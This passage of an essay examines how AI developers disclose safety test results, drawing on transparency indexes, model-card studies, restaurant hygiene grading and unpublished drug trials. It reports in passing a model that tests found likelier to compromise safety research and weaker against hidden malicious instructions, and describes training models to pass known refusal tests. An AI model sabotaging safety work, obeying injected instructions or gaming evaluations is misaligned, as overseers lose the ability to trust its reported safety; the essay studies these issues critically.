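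The lack of information about overlap between test questions and training data is harder to excuse, because that information would not help an attacker. Overlap can make a model look more capable than it is or, if the model was trained on the prompts in a refusal test, safer than it is.

Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for the gap between capability and risk tests. Capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could increase a company's liability and lead to lawsuits. If they are right, the gap would not close just because companies got better at testing.

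The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this does not show that companies became that much more secretive, because the researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine of the old ones unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies. Some earlier disclosures did stop. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

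A high score does not mean that a model is safe. IBM scored 95 for Granite 3.3, which belongs to a family of models much less expensive to build than a frontier model, and IBM had less to lose by describing how it was made. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into answering.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' practices as well as what they disclose. In July 2026, the highest grade for risk assessment was a C+, which went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. Eight of the nine companies did better on information sharing than on risk assessment, and Meta got the same grade for both. These grades involve more judgement than yes-or-no questions, but they suggest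 that better disclosure of tests would not be enough without better tests.

Most models have far less documentation than those from the leading companies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards for standard categories of information. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. Even a card with a safety section may contain little information about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that cards for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, frequently relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without describing any test.

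In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated how well the evidence in 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public programme for evaluating models, supported 412 of their claims. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Of the safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. Hugging Face hosts many small models, so these shares may not apply to the long system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

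For those, the most useful recent review is Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers could not use. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

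The reviewers' main criticism was that Anthropic reported worse safety results in the card but put them beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. It was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. A sevenfold increase from a very low rate could still be small, so readers would need both rates to judge it. They might not look for them if the headline suggested there was no problem.

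Simula also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. There may be a good security reason for this. But an outside researcher who tested the public version could mistake the lower performance for a lack of ability and conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Five years later, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen and customers had become more sensitive to hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%. Supporters of disclosure laws had an unusually good example, because a simple card seemed to have changed what businesses did and made people healthier.

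Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, questioned the health finding. The original study compared hospital data from Los Angeles and the rest of California for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that Southern California had an unusually large salmonella outbreak shortly before grading began, and that illness was already falling from that peak.

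They then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. They found nearly the same "effect" there. When they also corrected the statistical model, the effect of grading disappeared. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They confirmed that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the salmonella outbreak explains the same pattern without any effect from the grades, so the health benefit remains unproven.

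Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading since the original study. Officials or commentators cited the health finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Restaurant grading, itself a disclosure policy, had spread partly because of a reassuring result that few people had checked.

Disclosure has better conditions to work in restaurant grading than under the AI laws. Public inspectors grade restaurants on a common scale, and customers can read the grades at the door and easily eat elsewhere. AI developers mostly choose and run their own tests. If restaurant grades changed behaviour without a proven effect on health, lawmakers should not assume that a developer's summary of its own tests will make models safer.

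### Unpublished drug trials

American drug companies must report the results of all their later-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved, but they have had more freedom over what to publish in medical journals. In 2008 a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the two records for 12 antidepressants.

The FDA had 74 antidepressant trials on file and considered 38 of them positive. Companies had published all but one of the positive trials, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a commentary on the study. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* counts 23 unpublished trials, so 22 of the 36 trials without a positive result were unpublished. (The commentary gives 26 unpublished trials, but also gives their share as 31%, which fits 23.) The published studies made every drug look more effective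 than the FDA's data did, by about 10% for some drugs and about 40% for others.

Some companies had also made disappointing trials look successful when they published them, for instance by emphasising a favourable secondary result. A doctor who read every published study carefully would still have overestimated the drugs.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had published all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, but only seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% in the earlier comparison). The published studies exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, half as much as before.

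The published record for a single drug could be more misleading than the average. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative. The company published only the two positive trials, so anyone relying on the journals would have seen no negative results.

Between the approvals of the two groups of drugs, journals and lawmakers began requiring companies to register trials and report their results. Turner and colleagues could not show that these rules caused the improvement, and they had only four newer drugs to study. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which might have made them easier to publish whatever they found. But when a company publishes nothing, registration lets readers see that a trial took place and ask what happened to it.

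The comparison was possible only because the FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs. Outsiders cannot make a similar comparison with the EU's Model Reports, because those are confidential. Reporting everything to a regulator may protect the regulator from selective disclosure, but the public may still see only the results that developers choose to publish.

### For and against publication

The best argument for publishing test results is that other people can find mistakes and make comparisons that a developer would not, as outside reviewers did with Anthropic's test on RNA sequences. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* adds that publication helps researchers learn from one another's methods, which matters because those methods are still poor.

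A company can also be liable for what it publishes, for instance under California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Liability makes it riskier to fake a pass, so a published pass is more informative. It helps much less when a developer sincerely believes in a weak test.

Critics reply that publishing a score gives developers a reason to improve the score instead of the model. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Phillip Leslie himself warned that if health insurers were graded like restaurants, they might change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria even if the criteria were wrong. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that report cards on heart surgery had made society worse off because they affected which patients hospitals treated.

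A developer can do something similar by training a model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in a well-known test. The model then passes even if it would not refuse the same requests phrased differently. The test moves down the table in the earlier example, because most dangerous models now pass it, where few did before. Keeping some questions secret helps. Vanschoren gives the example of AI Luminate, a safety benchmark that mixes public and private prompts so that developers cannot simply prepare for them.

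The other danger is that people trust a result too much. A reader who mistakes a lax test for a strict one would put the risk at 0.6% when it is 9.5%, about 16 times as high. A hospital might then connect a model to its systems without adding its own controls, or a legislator might decide the problem was solved.

These objections are good reasons to distrust a pass reported without details, but they don't justify keeping results secret. Without published results, people would have to rely on companies' general assurances, which the maker of a dangerous model can easily give too. The objections are stronger against laws that accept a one-sentence summary, because such a summary reassures readers without giving them the information they need to judge that reassurance.

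### Reporting standards, samples and evaluators

Reporting standards are the easiest way to make results more useful. STREAM provides one for chemical and biological benchmarks, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for language model evaluations in general. If every card included the number of trials, the effort put into elicitation and the safeguards in place, readers could at least estimate where a test belonged in the table.

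But a developer can fill in every field for a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that its completeness score measures how fully a test is documented, not how rigorous it is, and that developers might use a high score for "safetywashing", or making a model look safer than the evidence justifies. A standard also cannot reveal tests that a developer ran and never reported. A public register could, if developers had to list their planned tests before running them, but neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires this. Some entries would have to be vague, since even the title of a weapons test may be sensitive.

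*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, demand evidence suited to each kind of claim. A claim that safeguards are adequate would need different evidence from a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This distinction is sensible, because a low score on a biology test doesn't show whether a model's filters work. But a conference can impose these requirements only on papers submitted to it, and companies can publish system cards on their own websites. Regulators could apply the same requirements more widely.

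Raw samples let readers check whether the tester scored the answers properly. The samples have to be random, since a developer choosing its own examples would pick clear ones, and there have to be more than the five per test that the EU Code requires. Developers could publish samples from harmless tests and have an outsider check those from dangerous tests.

Independent evaluators can make a test harder to pass by trying other prompts, removing safeguards and looking for failures that a developer has a reason to miss. But evaluators described as independent work under many different arrangements, and *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

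It also matters who controls publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers letting developers block an evaluator's adverse findings, which might persuade more developers to take part. The public might then learn only that a review took place. A company could announce that after any result, so the announcement alone is no evidence of safety. But if readers know that a review took place and that the company could have published the findings, they can treat the missing findings as a bad sign, much as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. The veto does the most damage when a company can also keep the review secret, because it can then hire several evaluators and announce only the one that approved.

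METR's Frontier Risk Report shows that companies will sometimes accept less control over what evaluators publish. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. However, METR removed some supporting context from its report without marking each omission. Evaluators will often have to leave things out, but readers can weigh a conclusion much better if they know which parts of it depend on evidence they have not seen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also proposes that evaluators give a developer time to correct a problem and then check whether it has done so, which would give readers more information than a single pass or fail.
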